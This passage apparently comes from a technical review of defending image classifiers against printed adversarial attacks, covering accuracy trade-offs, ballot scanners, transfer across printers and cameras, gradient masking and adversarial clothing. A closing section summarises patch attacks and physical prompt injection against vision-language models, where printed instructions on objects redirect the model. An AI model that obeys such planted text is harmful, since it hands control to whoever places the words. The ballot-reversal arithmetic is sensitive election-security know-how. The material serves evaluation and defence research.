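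These changes have narrowed the gap but not closed it. According to Bunzel, defended ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those published in 2024. Over the same period, the best undefended model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one comes closest to the best undefended model, trailing it by 4.3 points.

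### When is the defence worth its cost?

If a system receives 1,000,000 unattacked images, a defence that lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point adds 10,000 errors. If the defence also prevents 60 errors per 100 attacked images, the system would have to receive about 16,700 attacked images (10,000 ÷ 0.6) for the defence to prevent as many errors as it causes. Attacks would then make up about 1.6% of all images received.

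This assumes that all errors cost the same. More generally, the break-even number of attacked images is:

(unattacked images × accuracy lost × cost of an ordinary error) ÷ (share of attacked images saved × cost of a successful attack)

The table gives this number per million unattacked images, still assuming that the defence saves 60%.

| Clean accuracy lost | Equal costs | A successful attack costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
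|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,667 | 167 | 17 |
| 1 point | 16,667 | 1,667 | 167 |
| 8 points | 133,333 | 13,333 | 1,333 |

A successful attack will often do more harm than an ordinary error, because an attacker can choose the most harmful moment and the most useful wrong label. But ordinary errors can also be the more harmful kind. If they did five times as much harm as successful attacks, the defence would have to face about 83,000 attacked images to make up for a one-point loss in accuracy on ordinary images.

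For a system that reads prints, both inputs to this calculation have to come from recaptured images. The accuracy lost should be measured on clean recaptures, against a model trained with print-and-scan augmentation alone, and the share saved should be measured on printed attacks. Figures from a digital leaderboard could be badly wrong for either input.

Yang and colleagues point out that self-driving cars will rarely encounter adversarial signs, so a designer may prefer an accurate undefended classifier to a robust one that makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

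### Why ballots are a special case

Mahmood and colleagues ruled out training only on clear bubbles because, they state, voting is not an area where one can sacrifice clean accuracy. Kamal and colleagues found a similar conflict between robustness and clean accuracy with CaiT, also without adversarial training. On screen, the version trained only on clear bubbles resisted every l∞ attack at 16/255, while the version trained on all kinds of marks scored 50%. But on a mixture that included ticks, crosses and scribbles, the version trained only on clear bubbles had a clean accuracy of just 89.9%, compared with 99.6% for the other.

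Even a one-point loss in accuracy matters in a close race. The average state legislative race in Nevada in 2020 had about 34,000 votes. With two candidates, that means 68,000 bubbles, so a one-point loss adds 680 misread bubbles. A two-point margin is also 680 votes. The errors would partly cancel out if they affected both candidates' voters equally, but not if one candidate's supporters were more likely to use light ticks that the classifier misses.

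Errors from an attack don't cancel out, because they all favour the same candidate. Kamal and colleagues derive how many altered ballots it takes to reverse a result. They assume that every altered bubble fools the classifier and that officials discard double-marked ballots. Take the earlier race in which the leader has 45%, the trailing candidate has 43%, and 12% of voters leave the contest blank:

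- On 12% of altered ballots, the trailing candidate gains a vote from a blank.
- On 45%, the leader loses a vote because the ballot now appears double-marked.
- On the other 43%, the voter chose the trailing candidate anyway, so nothing changes.

Each altered ballot therefore reduces the lead by an average of 0.57 votes. Erasing an expected lead of 680 votes takes about 1,200 altered ballots (680 ÷ 0.57), and a 95% chance of winning takes about 1,700. If a defence stopped 60% of the attacks, erasing the lead would take about 3,000.

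By this calculation, a successful attack on a ballot does more damage than an ordinary error, which is a reason to use the defence. But the attack is hypothetical, while a loss of clean accuracy would cause errors in every election, including those that nobody attacks. Mahmood and colleagues recommend exploring ways for the machine to alert voters privately when their ballot has an ambiguous mark. Voters could then correct the mark before the machine counted it, so ordinary errors would do less harm.

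## Does the protection carry over to printers and cameras not used in training?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the protection carries over to new devices. A direct test would involve training a classifier on printed attacks, then testing it on new attacks printed, scanned or photographed with a device not used in training. The ballot studies can't show whether the protection carries over because each used a single printer and scanner.

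The evidence below comes from related tasks, such as detecting edited photographs and reading messages hidden in pictures. It suggests that what a network learns from one printer carries over only partly, and that training on widely varied simulated distortions carries over better. Most of it concerns unattacked images, so it is more informative about clean accuracy on new devices than about robust accuracy.

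### What a classifier can miss when it trains on one printer

The earlier two-pixel example shows how protection can be limited to one device. The classifier's score is 3a − b, and the printer replaces both pixels with their mean. Every recaptured training image therefore has two equal pixels, so each training update changes both weights by the same amount. Suppose that training lowers each weight by 0.75:

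| | Before training (weights 3 and −1) | After training (weights 2.25 and −1.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack on the training printer | 2ε | 0.5ε |
| Strongest attack on a printer that keeps both pixels sharp | 4ε | 4ε |

Adversarial training reduces the attack's effect by three-quarters on the training printer but does not reduce it on the sharper printer. The strongest attack on the sharper printer is (ε, −ε), whose effect depends on the difference between the two weights. Training changes both weights equally, so the difference stays at 4. More training on the training printer would not help, because its blur removes the (ε, −ε) pattern before the image reaches the classifier.

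Training on the sharper printer is safer in this example. Blurring a perturbation within ε produces another perturbation within ε, which the sharp printer could also have printed. A classifier that resists everything the sharp printer can produce therefore resists the blurred perturbations too. Real printers also differ in colour, brightness and dot pattern, so one is rarely just a sharper version of another, but a developer who can choose should still include the sharpest printer available.

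If all the attacked images in the training set come from an inkjet and all the unattacked ones from a laser printer, the classifier may learn to treat inkjet dots as a sign of an attack and adjust its output accordingly. It would then appear robust until somebody printed an attack on a laser printer. Developers can remove this clue by printing attacked and unattacked images of every class on every machine.

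### Can a network tell printers apart?

Purnekar and colleagues attacked a network built for source-printer identification, a task that other researchers have also studied. Kim, Hou and Lee (2017), in *Learning deep features for source color laser printer identification*, distinguished eight colour laser printers with a network that first learned to separate the halftone patterns of the different inks. Ferreira and Barni (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Printer Source Attribution Classifiers in the Physical Domain*, reached about 97% accuracy with 12 printers. Their network recognised at least 98% of the test pages from ten of them.

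These results show that scans carry traits of the printer, and that a network can learn those traits when its training rewards it. A classifier of signs or ballots might learn them too, but that is an inference. Recognising the printer helps such a classifier only if the printer is linked to the label or to the attack.

A network can also learn to recognise a printer only on the kind of content used in training. *Source Printer Identification from Document Images Acquired using Smartphone* (2020) trained a network on scanned text in the Cambria font. It identified the correct printer for every Cambria test page, but for only 17% to 31% of pages in three other fonts. *Source Printer Identification using Printer Specific Pooling of Letter Descriptors* (2021) reports that most existing methods have this weakness. The networks had apparently learned how each printer draws particular letters.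 A defended classifier might similarly fail on a printer used in training when the printed content changes.

Ferreira and Barni also tried to protect their network, in an experiment closer to the full defence than most. Scanning and reprinting a page was enough to fool the original network more than 70% of the time, so they added 200 real reprints to the training data. They then created PGD and basic iterative attacks on the retrained network and reprinted the attacked images. Fewer than 10% of these attacks worked, while an attack using EOT worked on 39 of 100 images.

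The reprints used for training contained no optimised perturbations, so the experiment tested print-and-scan augmentation without the search for worst-case attacks. The researchers made every training and test reprint on one Kyocera printer, so the correct answer for a reprint was always "Kyocera". The network could have learned that signs of double printing mean "Kyocera", which would be wrong for pages reprinted on any other machine. Reprinting the attacks on a second printer would have tested for this. The researchers did not report how the network handled the same printed PGD attacks before retraining, so it is unclear how much the retraining helped.

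### Attacks that work on other devices

Jan and colleagues tested whether their D2P attacks still worked when they replaced the iPhone, the Canon inkjet printer or the classifier, one at a time. They measured how often the classifier ranked the attacker's chosen label first. The table includes plain EOT for comparison.

| What changed | D2P | EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 78% |
| Phone (a Motorola) | 90% | 68% |
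| Printer (a Xerox laser printer) | 97% | 91% |
| Classifier (three tested) | 35–54% | 17–45% |

The attacks depended much more on the classifier than on the devices. Jan and colleagues believe that D2P did better on the Xerox because it prints more sharply, at 1,600 dpi against the Canon's 600. The simulator had overestimated how much detail printing would remove, so the attacks were stronger than they needed to be on the Xerox.

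The EOT results suggest a simpler explanation: a sharper printer probably preserves any perturbation better, whether or not the attacker used a simulator. EOT gained 13 percentage points from the same change of printer, while D2P gained six, though D2P had less room to improve. The samples are small, and six points is only about six of the 102 images. The team also never changed the phone and the printer together.

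Evidence that attacks transfer between devices does not show that defences also transfer. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works on the new device, whereas the defence has to withstand every perturbation that survives there. In the two-pixel example, the perturbation (ε, ε) has the same effect on both printers, so that attack transfers perfectly, but the defence learned on the blurry printer still fails against a different perturbation on the sharp one.

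The Xerox result suggests that if a developer trains with an ordinary office printer, an attacker with a better one may be able to print stronger attacks than any in the training set.

### Retraining on one printer and testing on others

The clearest measurement of what carries over between printers comes from image forensics. In *Printing and scanning investigation for image counter forensics*, Joren, Gupta and Raviv (2022) give the full results of the three-printer experiment mentioned earlier. They studied detectors that classify a photograph as unaltered, blurred, smoothed with a median filter, or altered with added noise, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

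The team printed 900 pages on a Dell and two Xerox printers, scanned them all on the Dell, and cut the scans into more than 6,000 blocks. Three detectors labelled over 99% of digital images correctly but did no better than guessing on the prints. The team then retrained them on prints. These are the results for the network that the team designed:

| Training images | First Xerox | Dell | Second Xerox |
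|---|---|---|---|
| Digital originals | 24% | 23% | 24% |
| Prints from the first Xerox | 75% | 46% | 57% |
| Prints from all three printers | 70% | 71% | 66% |

Retraining on the first Xerox raised accuracy there to about 50 points above guessing. Accuracy was 21 points above guessing on the Dell and 32 on the second Xerox, so roughly 40% to 65% of the benefit carried over to the printers not used in training. The scanner was the same throughout, and a new one might have reduced that share further.

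The best network on the training printer was not the best on the others. Xception, a standard network, reached only 67% on the first Xerox but slightly outperformed the team's own network on the Dell, with 48%, and on the second Xerox, with 61%. A developer who compares models only on the training printer could choose one that does worse on other printers.

The table supports a more favourable reading of the combined set than that of Joren and colleagues, who concluded that it did not help. Combining the printers' data lowered accuracy on the first Xerox by about six points but raised it by 26 on the Dell and nine on the second Xerox, giving one network that worked about equally well on all three. These results do not show how well the network would work on a fourth printer.

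The networks also lost accuracy on digital images when trained only on prints. After training on prints from all three printers, the team's network labelled 24% of the digital originals correctly. When digital originals made up a quarter of the training set, its accuracy on them rose to 96%, and its accuracy on prints stayed between 66% and 70%.

Forensic detectors may be unusually sensitive to the printer because they rely on faint traces in the pixels, which printing easily destroys. The outline of a road sign is much harder to destroy, so a sign classifier's clean accuracy should vary less between printers. But faint adversarial perturbations are about as delicate as forensic traces, so the classifier's robust accuracy could vary as much as a forensic detector's accuracy.

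### New scanners and cameras

Experiments on face morphs provide little evidence about devices not used in training. Paulo and colleagues scanned their printed portraits on a second scanner and found an average error rate of 39% to 40%, compared with about 42% on the first. But both scanners came from the same manufacturer, and the detectors had never trained on prints. The result shows that two similar scanners impair detection to a similar degree, but the experiment didn't test whether training on one would help with the other.

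Neddo, Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios*, found that leaving printed and scanned morphs out of training can raise a detector's rate of missed morphs by up to 96%. They used only one printer and one scanner, so this measures the effect of training without any prints, not the effect of changing devices. Of the seven earlier print-and-scan morph studies that Paulo and colleagues list, only two clearly used more than one printer.

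Research on hiding messages in pictures includes a true held-out test for cameras. One network adds a faint pattern that encodes the message, and a second network decodes it from a photograph of the picture. In *Light Field Messaging With Deep Photographic Steganography*, Wengrowski (2019) displayed the pictures on screens and trained a third network to simulate the effect of displaying and photographing them, using over a million photographs from 25 pairs of cameras and screens. The table shows the share of message bits that the second network got wrong when the camera faced the screen directly. Random guessing would get 50% wrong.

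| Devices | Bits misread |
|---|---|
| Five pairs used in training (average) | 7.4% |
| New Sony camera with two new laptops | 7.3% and 9.2% |
| New Nikon camera with the same laptops | 17.6% and 20.5% |

Much of the benefit carried over, since without the simulator the reader did no better than guessing on any pair. The reader did about as well with the Sony as with the familiar cameras, but its error rate more than doubled with the Nikon. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) describes the system's performance as unsatisfactory, especially on unknown pairs.

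A hidden message resembles an adversarial perturbation, since both are small changes optimised to survive recapture. But the networks that write and read the message are trained to work together, whereas an attacker works against the classifier. These tests therefore show how well a simulated channel matches new devices, but not whether a classifier would resist attacks printed or photographed with them.

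### How to test the defence on held-out devices

Suppose a developer has five printers and four cameras, which make 20 pairs. Holding out one printer and one camera divides the pairs into four groups:

| | Three training cameras | One held-out camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Four training printers** | 12 pairs for training | 4 pairs with only the camera new |
| **One held-out printer** | 3 pairs with only the printer new | 1 pair with both new |

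The developer trains on the 12 printer-camera pairs, then tests new images on all 20. Reporting the results separately for each group of pairs shows whether the printer or the camera causes any loss of protection.

Which group matters most depends on the system. Election officials own their scanners and can use them in training, but the attacker chooses the printer, so the three pairs with only a new printer matter most for them. An app that has to run on any phone will be used with new cameras as well as new printers.

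The attacks in each group have to suit the devices in that group. If the developer only reuses attacks prepared for the training printers, they might fail on the new printer because they don't carry over to it, which could make the defence look more effective than it is. The developer can avoid this by measuring the new printer and optimising new attacks through a simulation of it. The developer should also test an undefended classifier on the same sheets. If the attacks fail against that classifier too, they were too weak to test the defence.

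A second defended classifier, trained on all 20 pairs, shows how much protection was possible. The share of the protection that carries over is then:

(robust accuracy when held out − undefended accuracy) ÷ (robust accuracy when included − undefended accuracy)

Suppose that, on attacked images from the new device, the undefended classifier is 20% accurate, a defended classifier trained without that device is 50% accurate, and one trained with it is 60% accurate. Then (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 75%, of the protection carries over. Comparing the same classifiers on unattacked recaptures would show whether the new device lowers clean accuracy.

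To tell whether the print-and-scan step is worthwhile, the developer would also need to compare against a classifier given ordinary digital adversarial training. That classifier has never learned any printer's traits, so it might do relatively well on a new printer.

A single held-out printer may be unusually easy or difficult. Repeating the whole procedure five times would allow each printer to be held out once and each camera at least once. The five results would not be fully independent, because the training sets would overlap.

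### How many new devices are enough?

Testing 1,000 images on one new printer gives a precise result for that printer but provides little evidence about others. To draw conclusions about printers in general, the developer has to treat the number of printers tested, rather than the number of images, as the sample size.

The developer first needs a definition of success, such as robust accuracy within five points of the level on the training devices. If the defence fails on a share p of all devices, the probability that it succeeds on n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with n successes, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5%:

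p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five devices, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Success on all five is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

| New devices tested, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

This calculation assumes that the developer picks devices at random from all those that might be used. If the five printers came from one office, and perhaps from a single manufacturer, the conclusion would be weaker. Twenty pairs built from five printers also provide at most five independent tests of printers.

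An attacker can try several printers and use whichever one works. If the defence fails on 10% of printers, an attacker who tries ten different ones has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that defeats it. A low failure rate across devices is therefore less reassuring for attacked images than for ordinary ones.

### Training on random distortions

The best evidence for any remedy concerns simulation with widely varied settings. *StegaStamp* (2019) describes another system that hides messages in pictures, this time for printing as well as for screens. Its developers did not imitate any particular device. During training, they applied random distortions from broad ranges:

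- **Perspective:** each corner of the picture moved by up to 10% of its width.
- **Blur:** both camera shake and poor focus, at random strengths.
- **Colour:** shifts in hue, loss of colour, contrast between half and one and a half times the original, and large changes in brightness.
- **Noise and compression:** random noise, and JPEG quality between 50 and 100.

They then tested the system on three printers, three screens and three cameras. Every device was new to the system, because no real photographs of prints or screens had gone into training the message reader. Across 1,890 photographs, it read 98.7% of the bits correctly. The results for prints were:

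| Printer | Webcam | Phone | Digital SLR camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large office laser printer | 95.9% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Consumer laser printer | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Commercial press | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The system worked on all nine pairs of printer and camera, though the choice of printer mattered slightly more than the choice of camera. The developers also tested Wengrowski's system, which was trained on a million real photographs of screens, with the consumer printer and the phone. It worked fairly well on screens but did not carry over to prints, so those photographs were less useful for reading prints than simple random distortions.

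The kind of distortion used in training also mattered. A reader trained without distortion did no better than guessing on real prints. Training on changes in colour, noise and compression helped somewhat, perspective and blur helped considerably more, and combining them all worked best. This fits the two-pixel example, where random blur would sometimes leave the pixels sharp, exposing the classifier to (ε, −ε).

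Training on such broad ranges is difficult at first, so the developers had to start with no distortion and increase it gradually, increasing perspective distortion most slowly. Adversarial training might need a similar schedule for both the distortions and the perturbation budget.

The developers tested under favourable conditions, photographing the prints in a darkroom under fixed lighting and cropping the photographs by hand, although the system also worked in handheld videos indoors and outdoors. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) argues that such a simple simulation may fail under varied lighting and shadows, and reports that using distortions from 3D rendering gave better results in many scenes. The tests also used only three printers, and by the earlier calculation, success on all three still allows a failure rate of up to 63%.

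Two other results are consistent with varied simulation being helpful, though neither involved a held-out printer. Purnekar found that simulated print-and-scan augmentation made detectors of AI-generated images more robust to kinds of image processing absent from training. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, a morph detector called SelfMAD++ had an average error rate of 7% to 8% on the first scanner, while every other detector's exceeded 30%. SelfMAD++ was trained on simulated signs of morphing in general, and never on prints. It was also the best detector on digital images, so something other than the simulation may explain its lead.

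### More devices and recalibration

Adding real devices to the training set helps on those devices, as the experiments with forensic detectors showed. The benefit for other devices is less certain. Wengrowski's 25 pairs came from only five cameras and five screens, and the Nikon still caused many errors. Printing 100 sheets on each of ten printers would probably prepare a classifier for new printers better than printing 1,000 sheets on one, but none of these experiments compared the two.

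A developer could also improve a simulation by measuring several printers and cameras, then setting the ranges of its random distortions somewhat wider than the differences between those devices. This would cover some unmeasured devices without including distortions more severe than any realistic device would produce.

Recalibration means adjusting the system to a new device after training. An operator could photograph a chart of known colours with the new camera and use the photo to correct later images. The experiments above don't show how much this would help, because both message-hiding systems used cameras and screens at their factory settings.

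Correcting colour and contrast should help the classifier recognise ordinary images, but it can also strengthen attacks. If a new camera halves the contrast, it reduces a perturbation of 8 levels to 4, and software that restores the contrast brings it back to 8. The classifier then receives images like those it trained on, including attacks at their original strength.

An operator can calibrate a camera but not an attacker's printer. If that printer is sharper than the training printers, the operator could blur every incoming image to match the training printers' sharpness. In the two-pixel example, averaging the pixels after capture would remove (ε, −ε) completely. On real images, the blur would also remove detail that the classifier might need, and an attacker who knew about the blur could design a perturbation to survive it.

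## Can an attacker who knows the defence still succeed?

An attacker who knows the defence can often still succeed. In the clearest test of printed attacks so far, clothing designed to fool an adversarially trained person detector succeeded in 77% of video frames, while clothing designed for an undefended detector fooled the trained one in 5%.

A test of a defence has to include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. For adversarial training alone, an adaptive attack is a white-box attack on the trained weights. If the system has a denoiser or a filter, the attack has to account for that too.

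A weak test can make a fragile model look robust. Suppose a developer adds a filter that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. Pixels of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to move the pixel, and the classifier appears to resist the attack. But changing the pixel from 100 to 113 changes the filter's output from 96 to 128, so the filter turns a change of 13 levels into one of 32.

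Gradient masking occurs when an attack gets a wrong or useless gradient but the model stays vulnerable. Mahmood and colleagues note that developers have often tested new defences with standard attacks such as PGD, and adaptive attacks have later broken those defences.

### Zero gradients without a defence

Gradient masking usually comes from a defence, but the rounding errors described earlier caused it in undefended ballot classifiers. To measure how common it was, Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 images. For SimpleCNN, it was zero for every filled bubble and for none of the blank ones. The SVM had no zero gradients.

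The rounding happens because the usual loss, cross-entropy, first turns the classifier's two scores into probabilities:

probability of "blank" = e^(blank score) ÷ (e^(filled score) + e^(blank score))

The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the correct one, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. The team compared the image from the earlier example, mark A, with a similar-looking mark B. Both were labelled "filled":

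| | Mark A | Mark B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "filled" | 49.2 | 18.5 |
| Score for "blank" | −48.6 | −18.1 |
| Exact probability of "blank" | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Computed probability of "blank" | 0 | about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Gradient | Zero | Tiny but usable |

Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and A's probability is far below that. B's gradient is also tiny, but its size doesn't matter because PGD uses only its sign.

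Using the difference between the two scores as the loss avoids the problem, because raising the wrong label's score by 1 always raises this loss by 1, however confident the classifier is. The table gives robust accuracy on screen with each loss. "Swatches" are the artificial ambiguous marks described earlier.

| Classifier and training images | Loss | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
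| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, bubbles and swatches | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, bubbles and swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 50.0% | 9.2% | 0% |

At 64/255, the first ResNet-20's accuracy fell from apparently perfect to 50%, but a change that large is easy to see. The classifier did resist faint digital attacks. At 16/255, the better attack caused errors on only 0.5% of images.

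The mistake was more serious for the second ResNet-20, which had no robustness. With cross-entropy at 16/255, this ResNet-20 seemed more robust than CaiT, although it was much less robust.

Three warning signs were visible in the cross-entropy results:

- An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. The first ResNet-20 stayed at 100%.
- A larger budget includes every attack that a smaller one allows, so accuracy shouldn't rise with the budget. The second ResNet-20 rose from 30% to 65%.
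- A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack. On the first ResNet-20 at 64/255, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to 50%, while three multi-step attacks left it at 100%.

Starting PGD from a random point doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the gradient can become zero again at a later step.

### The denoiser that the attacks ignored

The changed loss made the ballot attacks stronger, but the printed tests were still not fully adaptive because Mahmood and colleagues left the denoiser out of their attacks. ResNet-20's 96% accuracy on attacked blank bubbles at 16/255 was therefore measured against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the denoiser or the printer's distortions.

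A real attacker might know about the denoiser, since a manufacturer's published description of its ballot counter would presumably include it. Kamal and colleagues also appear to have tested an attacker who didn't know about it, since they designed their attacks on screen and added the denoiser after scanning. Neither study shows how far accuracy would fall if the attack accounted for the denoiser.

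### How much did knowing the channel help?

The 2024 experiment by Xu and colleagues with six printed photographs also shows how much an attack gains by accounting for the print-and-scan channel. The classifier had no defence. The table gives the number of photographs the classifier labelled correctly under ordinary attacks, calculated entirely on screen, and under straight-through attacks, which used photographs of the prints. Without an attack, the classifier labelled five correctly.

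| Budget | One-step, ordinary | One-step, using prints | PGD, ordinary | PGD, using prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD fooled the classifier on all six images on screen at every budget, but two or three of the six attacks failed when printed. The attacks that used prints removed this protection at budgets of 4/255 and above. An evaluator who printed only the ordinary PGD attacks might miss this and conclude that printing gave useful protection.

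Conversely, a digital test would have made the PGD attacks designed for paper look weak, because on screen they left three to five of the six images correctly labelled. An evaluator therefore has to test each attack through the channel it was designed for.

Accounting for distortions also made a large difference when Xu and colleagues tested attacks in a driving simulator, with 20 scenes and no printing. They placed patches in the scenes to mislead a detector of vehicles and pedestrians. Its average precision (AP) was 43.3 with a harmless picture in the patch's place:

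| Attack | AP |
|---|---|
| Unlimited changes, ignoring how the simulator draws the patch | 38.7 |
| Changes up to 2/255, accounting for it | 33.2 |
| Changes up to 8/255, accounting for it | 4.2 |
| Unlimited changes, accounting for it | 0.0 |

A barely visible patch that accounted for the simulator's distortions was more effective than one with no limit on its visibility that ignored them, so allowing more visible changes doesn't make up for a badly designed test.

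### Why some defences survive adaptive attacks

Surviving an adaptive attack is better evidence of robustness than surviving an ordinary one, but it matters why the attack failed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed many defences that find or suppress patches. SAC, which uses a trained network to find and remove patches, was easy to bypass, while PAD, which relies on a much larger segmentation model, was not.

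The researchers say PAD resists attacks because its gradients are difficult to optimise. This is a weak reason for confidence, because the ballot ResNet-20 also withstood attacks that couldn't use its gradients. A better attack might still succeed. PAD also takes about 32 seconds per image, which makes thorough testing slow.

A defence is stronger if the attacker has to weaken the patch to get past it. *SpaNN* (2025) tests its patch detector against an attacker with two goals, fooling the object detector and avoiding SpaNN, using seven different balances between the two. As the attacker gave more weight to avoiding SpaNN, the patch's effect on the object detector fell faster than SpaNN's ability to find the patch.

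The benchmark's researchers make the same argument for Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy, meaning dense and irregular detail. They say a smoother patch is harder for Jedi to find but less effective. This applies to patches of ordinary size, but Jedi did badly against printed clothing.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, published in October 2025, first tested how patch size affects FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. With patches of the usual size, the defended detector's AP was at least 53, compared with 37 for the undefended one. When the patches were made 1.5 times as wide, those designed for the undefended detector still left FNC's AP above 60, but those designed against FNC removed its advantage completely, a failure that a test with only the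 first kind would have missed.

Clothing covers even more of a person. The researchers optimised patterns on a computer-rendered figure, printed them on fabric and had it made into shirts and trousers. Two people wore the clothes while turning in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector, Faster R-CNN, did not draw a sufficiently accurate box around the person with a confidence above 0.5.

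The table gives success rates for three sets of clothes. The researchers designed the last set against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC, all at once.

| Defence | How it works | Designed for the undefended detector | Designed for the adversarially trained detector | Designed for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint digital changes | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
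| FNC | Limits strong internal signals | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| APE | Limits such signals in suspicious regions | 92.2% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
| LGS | Suppresses sharp changes between pixels | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | Filters regions with high entropy | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Jedi | Finds such regions and paints over them | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
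| NAPGuard | Detects patches | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| UDF | Adds a specially trained frame | 72.7% | 71.1% | 81.3% |

Adversarial training was by far the best defence against an attacker who didn't know about it. This agrees with the earlier video test, in which an adversarially trained detector found nearly everyone wearing clothes designed to fool an undefended one. Most of that protection disappeared when the attacker knew about the defence, but some remained. The best attack on the trained detector succeeded in 77% of frames, compared with 96% for the best attack on the undefended one.

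An attacker also may not need to know exactly which defence is in use. The researchers didn't optimise the last set of clothes against the other seven defences, yet it beat them in 70% to 96% of frames. In every column, the attack succeeded as often against SAC and NAPGuard as against no defence, which suggests that these two never detected the clothing as a patch.

Digital tests would have ranked the defences wrongly. The detector with Jedi had the highest AP of the nine against rendered versions of the last set, but four other defences did better on the real clothes.

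The success rates varied with the viewing angle and distance:

- **Angle.** At four metres, the last set succeeded in over 80% of frames from the front, whichever defence was in use. Most defences did best from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern.
- **Distance.** Averaged over all angles, success fell with distance for every defence except adversarial training and Jedi. It stayed above 20% for all nine at every distance tested.

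The researchers think the adversarially trained detector did worse at a distance because it is poor at finding small objects. Some of those misses might therefore have happened with ordinary clothes too.

The sample was small. All the rates in the table are consistent with 128 frames, and the frames show the same two people, so they are not independent. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 5.5% and 76.6%, but differences of a few points between defences mean little.

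The adversarial training in this study used only digital changes of up to 4/255, with no patches, clothing or prints. The study therefore shows that this common form of adversarial training fails against an informed attacker with printed clothes. It doesn't show whether training on patches or through a print-and-scan channel would do better. The nine defences did not include Li and colleagues' PBCAT, which trains on patches and faint changes together.

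No published reply appears to test such a detector on these clothes. Newer attacks have appeared, including camouflage clothing for which *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

### Printed attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) states that physical attacks on these models have not been studied systematically. The attack it presents uses projected light, which adversarial training on prints would not cover.

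The closest work on patches is *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025). It added faint patches covering about 1% of the image to 992 street photographs, trying to make models describe a stop sign that wasn't there. It designed the patches on other image models, without access to the target models' weights. The table gives success rates on digital images, with and without a defence that processes the image first.

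| Model | No defence | JPEG compression | SAC | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 33.9% | 33.3% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 37.2% | 33.6% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 11.8% | 10.3% | 7.6% |

PAD helped most, but Guo and colleagues appear to have designed the patches without these defences in mind, so an adaptive attack might work better against them. They also tried the attack in ten real scenes and show one where it worked. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

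Printed words may be a bigger problem for these models than perturbations. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put misleading written instructions on ordinary objects in the camera's view. The attack succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulations with ten models, and over 80% of the time on a real ground vehicle, despite changes in distance, lighting and motion blur.

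Training on perturbations may not help here, because the model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as instructions. The words survive printing easily because people design text to be legible on paper. Guo and colleagues did not test adversarial training as a defence, and there appears to be no published test of an adversarially trained vision-language model on printed attacks.

### The minimum test for a claim of robustness

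A developer who claims that a classifier resists printed attacks should do at least the following:

1. Optimise the attacks through the print-and-scan channel and every defensive component. For a ballot counter, this includes the denoiser. If a component has no useful gradient, the developer should try several approximations and check that the loss really rises.
2. Use several budgets, including an unlimited one. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and eventually reach zero.
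3. Use several norms, and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If three attacks each fool a different 20% of images, each test alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%, but the combined figure is 40%.
4. Print the attacks and recapture them, along with unattacked images. Kamal and colleagues likewise conclude that future work on voting has to include physical tests. A claim about other printers or cameras also needs held-out devices.
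5. Capture each print several times and record which captures fool the classifier.

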